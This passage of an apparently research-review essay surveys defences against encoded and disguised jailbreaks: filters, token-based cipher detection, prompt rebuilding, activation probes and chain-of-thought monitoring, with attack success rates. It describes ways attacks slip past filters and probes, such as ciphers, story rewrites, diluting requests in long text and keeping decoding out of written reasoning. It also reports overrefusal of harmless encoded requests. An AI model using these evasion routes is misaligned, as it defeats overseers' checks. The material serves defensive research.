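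Another objection is that the theorem describes the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real filters fail. In response, Ball and colleagues ran a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two filters, Meta's Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) and Google's ShieldGemma (2 billion). They tested each prompt in its original form and in five standard encodings. Llama Guard let through 34% of the original prompts and between 66% and 88% of the encoded ones, depending on the encoding. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the originals and between 78% and 92% of the encoded prompts.

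The Llama Guard result is good evidence that a small filter can miss a request merely because it is encoded. ShieldGemma missed so many of the original prompts that its results show little about encoding. Neither result shows how often a full attack would succeed, since a prompt that passes the filter may still confuse the model or be refused. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large model with safety training, the paper gives two examples but no success rate.

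A developer might instead have the filter reject anything it cannot read. This does not help against the construction in the proof, where the filter receives only ordinary sentences. It helps much more in practice, because the ciphers people use against real models usually look strange.

The developer could also make the filter as capable as the model. The main theorem does not rule this out. Its authors offer several replies:

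- If the filter could do everything the model can, people could use the filter and discard the untrusted model.
- Somebody would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe, which is the original problem again.
- A filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive.

The cost is a real objection, but the other two replies seem weaker when the developer trusts the model and is worried about its users. A company would not replace its assistant with a classifier, and a classifier that only accepts or rejects prompts offers an attacker much less than an assistant that writes answers. Anthropic has used classifiers of the same size as the model they guard. In their first system, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard another copy of the same model.

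Even so, two models of equal size may not do equal amounts of computation. The input classifier in that system read the prompt and gave its verdict as the next token. A guarded model that writes a long chain of thought can perform many more sequential steps before it answers, so it might still decode requests that an identical model could not decode if it had to answer immediately.

The theorem also leaves open whether checks inside the model would succeed. After M′ has decrypted the hidden request, the plain text exists somewhere in its computation, so a probe would not have to solve the puzzle. It would still have to find the request among the activations, and the proof does not show that it could. There are reasons to doubt that it could. Ball and colleagues describe the attack by Fairoze and colleagues as a failure of the safety training inside commercial models, which did not recognize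 the disguised commands even though the models could decode them. SoS-VO's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, a summary on a security research site, describes a proof that someone can plant backdoors in neural networks that are as hard to detect as modern encryption is to break, though the proof deals mainly with fairly simple networks.

Nor does the prompt theorem rule out a check on the answer. M′ responds to the hidden request just as M would to an open one, so the answer may be plainly harmful. (Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about answers whose harm is itself hard to recognize.)

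### What Anthropic's input classifier added

Sharma and colleagues found that adding an input classifier to Anthropic's safety-trained model cut the success rate of attacks from about 14% to 2%. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safety training would give.

The researchers added the input classifier first, so the test doesn't show how well the output classifier would have done alone. The result also comes from the system that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes the 2% less impressive. But the researchers later built an improved version with the same rules about what to block. It had a lower attack success rate on these prompts and wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic. No testers had tried to break that version, so its advantage may partly reflect that the attacks were designed for another system.

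The input classifier looked for harmful requests and protected the output classifier, which judged the answer without seeing the prompt. To provide this protection, Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts in which the user tried to set up a code with the model or asked for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. The classifier only needs to recognize that the user is proposing a code, not discover what the user wants.

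To prepare the classifier for disguised requests, the researchers generated harmful and harmless examples, then translated, paraphrased and otherwise transformed them. More transformations and more training data generally made the classifiers more robust. Across five model sizes, larger classifiers caught more attacks, and larger input classifiers lost less performance on unfamiliar attacks.

Human testers tried encodings. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, they submitted 113 reports that the researchers considered relevant, but none contained answers to all ten target questions at even half the normal level of detail. The most successful reports mainly used innocent-sounding paraphrases and very long answers that earned points from the grading system. None of the successful attacks used established universal jailbreaks that stated the harmful request openly.

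Sharma and colleagues' second test was automated and used a different system, with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons. It included 5,681 attacks that used methods absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to less than 5%, and no single way of transforming the ten questions got answers to all of them. The full collection of attacks included ciphers, translation and rewording. Because the success rate is an average over many methods, one of them could still have succeeded more often.

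### Refusing text that a checker cannot read

A filter can often detect that a text is encoded without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a simple method based on tokens. A tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, gives words and word parts their own tokens if they appear often in the text used to build it. Encoded text contains few of these strings, so the tokenizer breaks it into shorter pieces.

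In one example, a passage of 613 characters takes up 128 tokens in English, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher replaces each letter with another, the passage still has 613 characters but takes up 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. The filter calculates this average and flags the prompt if the average is below a threshold. The best threshold was between 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the tokenizer. Since every prompt must be tokenized anyway, the check adds almost no computation.

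Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. It distinguished plain text from encoded text with at least 99.7% accuracy for all four tokenizers, and it worked on texts as short as about three tokens. They also tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones with the three small models they used, and computing it requires running a model.

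These accuracy figures do not show how the filter would perform on a real service, where nearly all prompts are plain. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of plain prompts, it would produce 2,000 false flags per million. Serial numbers, chemical formulas and rare names can also break into short tokens, so the error rate probably depends on what people use the service for.

Languages that do not use the Latin alphabet are a bigger problem, because the average was much worse at separating encoded English from ordinary Chinese or Arabic. A developer who relied on the average alone would block many people for writing in their own language. Zychlinski and Kainan's solution is to use a second tokenizer, built mainly for English, to recognize non-Latin scripts and treat them separately. But they did not study encoded Chinese or Arabic, so exempting these languages might let encoded text in them through.

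Attackers can also place a short encoded passage inside a long normal prompt, which raises the average. To catch this, the filter can slide a small window, for example of five tokens, along the text. This creates more opportunities for error, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 such windows. If each window had a one in 10,000 chance of a false flag, independently of the others, nearly one in ten harmless prompts of this length would be flagged. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the filter would still need a much stricter threshold for windows than for whole prompts.

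Even a perfect detector of encoded text would flag some harmless prompts. Like the student with the cipher homework, programmers who paste in Base64 data from a faulty program and people who send puzzles have ordinary reasons to use encoded text. If 0.2% of harmless prompts contained encoded text for such reasons, a service that refused all encoded text would turn away 2,000 harmless prompts per million, twice the 0.1% refusal rate that Anthropic allowed for most of its 2026 classifiers.

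Instead of refusing flagged prompts, a developer could send them to a second checker with enough ability and time to decode them. The student would then get an answer after a short delay. This works only if the second checker can decode whatever the guarded model can, so the computational gap remains, but the developer pays for a capable checker on only a small share of traffic. If even the second checker cannot read a cipher, the developer must still choose between refusing some honest users and letting some attacks through.

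Counting characters per token also misses requests hidden in normal language, because code words, riddles and requests scattered through a prompt in whole words are all made of ordinary tokens.

### Rebuilding a prompt to see what is missing

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, test a check that looks for requests hidden in the structure of a prompt. It uses a language model in three steps:

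1. The model turns the prompt into an outline of its parts and how they fit together.
2. Working only from the outline, the model writes a new version of the request.
3. The model compares the original, the outline and the new version, and rejects the prompt if important content has gone missing.

Suppose a prompt contains a program that stores the question about the capital of Texas as three strings, and tells the guarded model to join them and answer the question. The outline might mention only a program that joins strings, so the new version would ask only for that program. Comparing the two versions would show that the original also told the model to answer whatever the strings spelled out. The check could flag this instruction without working out that the question was about Texas.

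The method exploits the fact that a request can't always be recovered from its outline. If two different requests produce the same outline, no one can tell from the outline alone which request it came from. Content that the outline omits is therefore likely to be missing from the new version too.

Some harmful prompts are easy to summarize, such as a fluent story that leads up to a forbidden question. Yin and colleagues therefore run a second check at the same time, in which the model judges the meaning of the original prompt directly. The system blocks the prompt if either check rejects it. They tested each check alone and both together, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B:

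| Type of prompt | No defence | Rebuilding only | Direct judgement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in program code and similar structures (CodeAttack) | 15.2% succeeded | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Fluent attacks that another model had refined (PAIR) | 45.1% succeeded | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Role-play attacks (DAN) | 42.8% succeeded | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.1% refused | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

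Rebuilding the prompt works very well against attacks that depend on structure. On the hardest type of program-based attack, the full system reduced the success rate from 96.9% to 0.2%. Against role-play, rebuilding alone made almost no difference. The results also provide little evidence about encoded requests, because none of the cipher prompts in the CodeAttack collection succeeded against Qwen2.5-72B even without a defence.

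The system refused 1.9% of harmless prompts, which would be 19,000 per million. Some other defences in the comparison refused far more. SmoothLLM, which tests several altered copies of each prompt, reduced the average attack success rate to 0.4% but refused 96% of harmless prompts. A long legitimate document or program could be especially difficult for the rebuilding check, because an outline has to leave out more of it.

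Yin and colleagues report that their system made responses only 5% slower. The guarded model starts writing while the checks run, and the service holds back the answer until they finish. The short delay understates the added computation, because the checks require four extra calls to a 72-billion-parameter model. This is the same model that the checks protect, so the filter is about as capable as the guarded model. The timing also comes from a small test that handled one request at a time, and a busy service would need more hardware to match it.

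The attacks in the table were fixed in advance. Yin and colleagues also ran three automated attackers that revised their prompts in response to the defended system. Each attacker had 100 harmful goals, and they succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of them.

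## Reading the model's activations

A prompt filter has to decode a disguised request itself, which is difficult if the guarded model has more skill or time than the filter. A probe that reads the model's activations may avoid this problem because it relies on the model's decoding. For example, to answer a Base64-encoded question about the capital of Texas, the model has to understand the question, so its activations should represent the plain meaning at some point.

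If this works, the computational gap stops growing as models improve, because when a model learns to decode a new cipher, the probe can read requests in that cipher too.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on five premises:

- The model recovers the meaning of the request within its own computation.
- Its activations represent harmful meaning in a form that a simple probe can pick out.
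- That form is similar for plain and disguised requests, so a probe trained on familiar forms also works on new ones.
- The signal appears at a token that the probe checks, early enough to stop the answer.
- Attackers cannot easily change the signal and still get a useful answer.

The first premise sometimes fails. In the first-letters test by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku never combined the letters internally, so a probe that checked only the prompt would have had little to detect. If a tool decrypts the request, the probe has to check the tool's result too. In a decomposition attack, the model never receives the whole harmful request.

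Good evidence supports the second premise, at least for requests in plain language. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of activations, can separate harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models from four families. A hundred labelled examples of each kind were enough to train it. It worked even on models that had been modified to stop refusing harmful requests. The study did not test prompts designed to evade the probe.

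It also found that a probe's weights depend on how researchers collect the activations. A probe built from the last token of each prompt and one built from the highest values across all tokens used almost unrelated patterns. Success with one probe therefore doesn't show that the model has a single internal marker for harm.

### How a streaming probe works

A streaming probe gives a new score at every token, so it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues built a linear one for Claude Sonnet 4.

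Let a_t be the list of activations at token t, with the lists from all layers joined end to end. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

z_t = v · a_t + b

Here v is the list of weights, which training adjusts. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)) turns the score z_t into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −4 means about 2%.

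A single token can score high by accident, for example because it is part of the name of a disease. During training, the probe therefore averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3, and the probe still classifies the passage as harmless. Averaging over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens worked less well.

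Training must also account for a mismatch between the labels and the task, because each label describes a whole exchange but the probe must judge an exchange before it is complete. Suppose two users paste the same program and ask for help tidying it. One conversation stays harmless, while the other goes on to reassemble a forbidden question. If training counted every token equally, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm, because half the exchanges that start this way are harmful. But the opening itself is harmless, and the probe should be able to score it that way.

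Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

L = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

L is the training loss and ℓ is the log loss. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The number τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores.

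For example, a harmful exchange might have three positions with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, where the first two are the harmless opening. Counting the positions equally would give a loss of about 2.7, nearly all of it from the opening. With the weights, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight and the loss falls to about 0.06, so training hardly penalizes the low scores at the start.

If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the third would be a false alarm. It would again receive 99.8% of the weight, and the loss would be about 3. This heavy penalty suits a streaming check, because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

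When the probe is in use, it replaces the 16-token average with a running average. At each token it combines the new score with the previous average, so it needs to store only one number.

The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the amount for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

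### Results on stored jailbreaks

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which paid testers had tried to get help with weapons. None of these testers' exchanges were in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe that used every layer let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

The all-layer probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which the researchers built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the probe.

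The probe and the external classifiers tended to make different mistakes. When the researchers ranked the jailbreak attempts by score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. So averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's reduced attack success much more than averaging the two classifiers' scores did. Anthropic's production system combines a probe with a classifier for this reason.

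Technical vocabulary causes many of the false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe trained with the weighted loss could flag a novelist's request for names for fictional diseases. Because the weights favour the highest scores, a few alarming words can be enough to trigger a flag.

The alternative probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows in an exchange, so the evidence has to appear in several places. It also penalizes sharp jumps in score within harmless exchanges. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, the alternative probe improved the detection rate by about 36%. It still flagged some players who asked for strategy advice about a video game in which the aim is to spread a virus.

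### Testing a probe on ciphers

He and colleagues then tested the third premise directly. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using exchanges about biological weapons. Next, they encoded the users' text in five ciphers that the model could not read. Two of the ciphers rearrange letters, and the others replace them with different letters, numerical codes or positions in a grid.

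Next, the researchers trained a separate version of the model to read each cipher, using encoded chatbot conversations and examples that explained the rule. They left the probes unchanged. The table shows the AUROC of their new probe before and after this training.

| Cipher | Before the model learned it | After the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters reordered by a number sequence | 0.620 | 0.988 |
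| Grid positions | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letters replaced by other letters | 0.615 | 0.987 |

The same probe scored 0.999 on plain text. Across this and three other types of probe, scores on enciphered text ranged from 0.570 to 0.672 before the model learned the ciphers and from 0.965 to 0.989 afterwards.

This is strong evidence that the probes picked up meaning the model had decoded, because the encoded text and the probes were the same in both conditions and only the model had changed. The low scores in the first condition are less worrying than they look, because a model that cannot read a request is unlikely to give a harmful answer to it, unless it can decode the request later with a tool or in its reasoning.

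A second experiment supports the same conclusion. He et al. trained a probe only on English exchanges and tested it on other languages. It scored 0.997, almost exactly the same as a probe trained on many languages. A model that handles both languages apparently represents a translated request much as it represents the original.

The cipher test doesn't cover several common situations. He and colleagues trained the model until it could read each cipher fluently. An attacker using a company's model will more often rely on its existing skills or explain a cipher in the prompt, and the model may then decode the text step by step in its chain of thought. In that case, the activations for the encoded prompt might contain little of its meaning, and the probe would have to catch the request once the model had written it out. This seems likely to work because the decoded text is plain, but the experiment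 doesn't show that it does.

The model was also small (8 billion parameters), and the cipher results include only the AUROC, not the share of attacks caught at a low false-positive rate. No one tried to defeat the probe, but He and colleagues suggest that an attacker could surround a request with harmless text to dilute the signal, or choose wording that keeps the probe's scores low.

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) had run a related test on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They studied services that let customers train a company's model on their own data. A malicious customer can use such a service to teach the model a cipher and then train it to answer harmful questions in that cipher.

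The probe, trained on plain text and several ciphers, correctly classified between 96.8% and 99.5% of harmful prompts in three ciphers it had not seen in training. One of these ciphers hid the message in innocent-looking verse. The probe caught 99.3% of those prompts, while a separate Claude model instructed to look for encoded messages caught 80.7%. The Claude model caught every harmful prompt in the other two ciphers. It had been instructed to reject encrypted messages, so it may have recognized that the text was encoded without decoding it.

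But when Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on plain text alone, it did much worse on unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved its performance greatly. This qualifies the result from He and colleagues, whose training data already included reconstruction attacks and disguised answers. Other differences could also explain the gap. Youstra and colleagues' probe read only the last token, and the attack they studied trained the model on harmful answers as well as on the cipher. It is still worthwhile for developers to include some disguised requests when training a probe, even if future attacks will use different disguises.

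The study also found many patterns that reveal harm. The researchers removed the pattern their probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and could repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. They warn that a single probe may therefore miss harm that shows up only in the other patterns.

### Probes for Gemini

A change in prompt length can defeat a probe even when the request isn't encoded. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed among huge amounts of ordinary code.

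A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of these requests. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt. If each of those tokens scores 10 and every other token scores −1, the average is still −0.999.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it missed 87.88%. Its weights must sum to one across the whole prompt, so a very large number of unimportant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones.

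The researchers' preferred design computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the result. But longer prompts contain more windows, and so more chances for a false alarm. The table shows how several designs handled this trade-off.

| Probe | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
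|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest 10-token window (preferred design) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Design found by automated search | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Highest single tokens, with 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.14% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times more expensive because the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory. The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests variations of a program.

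Even the preferred design would flag about 12,300 of every million long harmless prompts. A developer could hardly refuse them all, so Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with a language model. Their cascade accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model to decide.

When the language model judged about 8% of prompts, combining it with the probe produced fewer errors than using either alone. The combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost roughly one fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error ranges overlap, but the saving is clear. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini products.

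The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and another model checked that the answers were harmful. The preferred probe missed 42% of these prompts and 26% of attacks that became harmful gradually over several messages.

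The result for stories is a problem for the argument at the start of this section. Gemini evidently extracted enough of the hidden request to give a harmful answer, yet the probe often failed to detect it in the activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the text of the same prompts, missed only 21%. Flash may be more prone to flagging prompts in general, since it also flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with 7% for the probe. But reading the activations clearly gave the probe no automatic advantage over a capable model that read the prompt.

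### Where in the prompt the signal appears

Some probes fail because they look in the wrong place. Many read only the last token of the prompt, on the theory that the model has by then processed everything before it. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested such probes on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes caught about 95% of harmful requests in plain form. When Doda placed the same requests inside jailbreak templates, such as role-play instructions, detection fell:

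| Model | Plain requests caught | Same requests in templates caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% |

Giving the probes more capacity did not reliably help. Doda then ran them on every token of the prompts they had missed. Software could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of these prompts. The probe scored the request as harmful in all 279, but the signal had faded by the last token.

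Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every prompt in a test set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The way activations changed from token to token was more informative. Doda trained a simple statistical model to judge whether those changes were more typical of harmful or harmless prompts. It recovered 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless questions. That is still too many harmless questions for a service to refuse, and Doda presents the method as a way to study failures, not as a finished safeguard.

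These templates left the harmful request in plain words, and the signal can fade even then. It may be even harder to find when the model has to assemble the request from pieces.

### Reading activations while the model answers

A probe can also monitor activations while the model writes its answer. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared activations at the end of jailbreak prompts with activations during the answers. At the end of the prompt, the activations often looked like those of harmless requests, but they moved towards the region typical of harmful requests as the models wrote.

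TrajGuard measures this movement. The researchers first recorded activations for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions and found the centre of each group. At every token of an answer, the system computes

risk = distance from the harmless centre − distance from the harmful centre

The distances account for how widely each group spreads in different directions. The system smooths the risk over eight tokens and several layers. If the risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the answer and has a language model judge the text.

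For most types of attack, the system stopped the answer after an average of 18 to 33 tokens, or a sentence or two. It took about 86 tokens when the attack nested the request inside layers of fiction. Across 12 types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the attacks' average success rate fell from 57% to 4%. The language model was necessary to keep false alarms down. Without it, the system wrongly stopped 18.4% of harmless answers in a test on another model.

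Waiting until the model starts to answer somewhat weakens the original argument, because once the model has written the first steps of a harmful procedure, its activations partly reflect that text. The probe may be detecting a harmful answer rather than the model's early interpretation of the request. For a developer, the practical difference is that a few words may reach the user before the probe raises an alarm.

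Timing matters for other checks too. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. At a random 20% of tokens, the system temporarily adds "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer. It then measures how likely a specially trained copy of the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the phrase is likely enough, the system stops the answer.

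With Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the share of jailbreaks that failed from 31% to 95%. The check worked best right after the model wrote something harmful. A single check at the end was much less effective, perhaps because later text made the warning a less natural continuation.

Diffusion language models start with a blank answer and fill in its words over several rounds, so a monitor can read activations for the answer before any of it is written. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that these activations revealed attacks that a probe on the prompt had missed. The gain was largest for an attack that targets diffusion models by mixing text with blanks for them to fill in. Most commercial chatbots write one token after another, so they have no such activations to read.

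In November 2026, Mitra added a note to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) saying that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's experimental results unsupported. The paper had reported that, in ordinary models, a probe on the first few tokens of an answer stopped attacks in which the user supplies the beginning of the model's reply.

Ciphers were among the hardest attacks for TrajGuard. On Llama 3.1 8B, the system reduced their success rate only from 20% to 14%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the second-stage judge, a language model, with one trained on examples of ciphers and nested fiction, the rate fell to 6%. The first stage had not changed, so it must already have flagged many of the attacks that originally got through. The original judge let those answers continue, probably because it had to work from the encoded text. A probe may not need to decode the text, but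 a model that makes the final decision by reading it still has to.

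## Judging the request in the model's written reasoning

A model that needs several steps to decode a request may write the decoded request in its chain of thought. Given the Base64 question about Texas, for example, it might write "This asks for the capital of Texas" before it answers. A checker can then read the request in plain English and judge it without knowing anything about ciphers.

Developers can train the guarded model to judge the request it has decoded in its chain of thought and to refuse if the request breaks the rules, or they can have a separate monitor read the chain of thought and block the answer. Either approach closes the computational gap for any request that the model decodes in writing.

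Writing a request out may also help the model recognize it. In the first-letters test by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to refuse only after restating the request in its answer. With a chain of thought, the model can restate the request before it starts to answer.

### Teaching a model the rules

In older forms of safety training, developers used written rules to decide which answers to reward, but the model never received the rules and had to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used it for o1, an early reasoning model, in four steps:

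1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give a model prompts together with the rules that apply to them, and collect its reasoning and answers. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples. Then delete the rules from the prompts.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples. Since the prompts no longer contain the rules, the model has to learn to recall them.
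4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a model that has the rules scoring the results.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The user asks for a reply in plain text and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. The model keeps the decoded message out of its answer, but writes it out in full in its chain of thought and identifies it as a request for help in avoiding the police. It then checks the policy, considers whether the formatting instructions change anything, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses.

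This is one transcript that OpenAI selected. The company also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google, without refusing more harmless prompts. Its announcement gives no separate figure for encoded requests. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi points out that people designed these jailbreaks for models without such training, and expects new ones aimed at o1's reasoning.

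### Does a refusal show that the model understood?

*MetaCipher* (2025) tested 12 models on harmful requests encoded with 21 ciphers. All but one of the reasoning models gave harmful answers much less often than the models without reasoning. The paper attributes this to reasoning models decoding the request in writing and then rejecting it. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, 45% of the requests succeeded with at least one cipher, compared with over 93% for every model without reasoning. The comparison does not isolate the effect of written decoding, since the two groups of models probably differ in other ways, including their safety training.

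A model might also refuse an encoded request because it looks encoded, without understanding it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending four models harmless requests in the same form as harmful ones. They replaced letters with lookalike characters and added a template that labeled the text as encoded. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not reason in writing before answering.

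| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused | Encoded harmful requests refused | Encoded harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

The researchers define the harm gap as the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Llama's gap fell from 82 percentage points to zero when they encoded the requests. Llama would have ranked as the safest of the four models on a test that used only harmful requests.

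The size of this effect depends on the encoding. With a different set of characters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. For two of the models, the template shrank the gap more than the changed letters did.

A model that judges the decoded text should do well on this measure, because it would refuse the harmful requests and still solve the student's homework cipher. To test this, researchers have to encode both harmful and harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues found that studies of encoded attacks routinely fail to do so, and OpenAI's announcement reports no such test for o1.

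### Stating the user's intent before answering

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to begin every answer by stating what the user wanted. Their method, Intent-FT, used only 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with the plain request behind it. For each pair, a stronger model wrote a short explanation of how the plain request followed from the disguised one, and then a safe reply.

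The researchers added 500 ordinary prompts, each with a statement of intent and a normal answer. The statements did not label requests as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead the model to refuse a harmless request. After training, a marker at the end of each prompt made the model state the intent before answering.

The table compares this training with instructing a model to analyse intent. In the PAIR attack, another model refines the request, while in the adaptive attack, software revises the prompt up to 200 times.

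| Model | Attack | No defence | Instructed to analyse intent | Trained with Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 88% succeeded | 32% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Adaptive | 63% | 48% | 0% |

These rates count only answers that scored the maximum of 10 for harmfulness, so they leave out partial help. GPT-4.1 mini's answers under PAIR still averaged 6.5 after the training.

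Intent-FT's effect on harmless requests was mostly good. Yeo and colleagues tested models on 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How can I smash my exam next week". Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of these after Intent-FT, whereas ordinary safety training made them refuse more. On reasoning tests, Llama's scores fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points, while Qwen's stayed the same or rose slightly.

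The study doesn't show whether the method works on ciphers. Yeo and colleagues left out a cipher attack because it succeeded less than half the time even without a defence. Their results concern requests disguised in readable language, where the difficulty is working out what the user wants.

### Decoding without writing anything down

A model may decode a request within its layers, without ever writing the plain text in its chain of thought. Wei and colleagues thought GPT-4 and an early Claude model had probably picked up Base64 from their general training text and learned to follow encoded instructions directly.

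In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found signs of silent decoding in a harmless setting. They gave models 20 solved examples of a task, such as judging whether a product review was positive, followed by a new case. In one version, they replaced certain words with unrelated ones, always using the same substitute for each word, such as "apple" for "school". In the other, they chose a new substitute at random each time, so nobody could recover the original word.

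Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.3% of the reviews correctly when words were replaced consistently and 64.7% when they were replaced randomly, without writing out any decoding. Most other combinations of model and task also showed a gain, though usually a smaller one. The researchers then converted the activations at each layer into predictions of the next word. As a replacement recurred, the later layers' predictions shifted from the original word towards the replacement, which suggests that the model was learning the substitution, though the researchers describe the trend as weak. However, the models had to infer the substitutions from examples, which is harder than using a cipher they already know.

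Longer problems are harder to solve without readable text. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, trained and prompted up to 10 models to reason about maths problems in each of 28 ciphers. Accuracy often fell sharply, even when the models could translate the cipher into English. The main exceptions were well-known ciphers such as ROT13, but even ROT13 was too hard for some models. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that four open models failed to reason legibly in ROT13 when prompted to, even about the capital of Hawaii, though Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded.

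An attacker might also tell the model to leave the decoding out of its reasoning. *MetaCipher* reports that this can work, but models generally follow such instructions poorly. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues gave models tasks such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time. Monitoring depends on this weakness, so OpenAI decided to track models' control over their reasoning from GPT-5.4 onwards.

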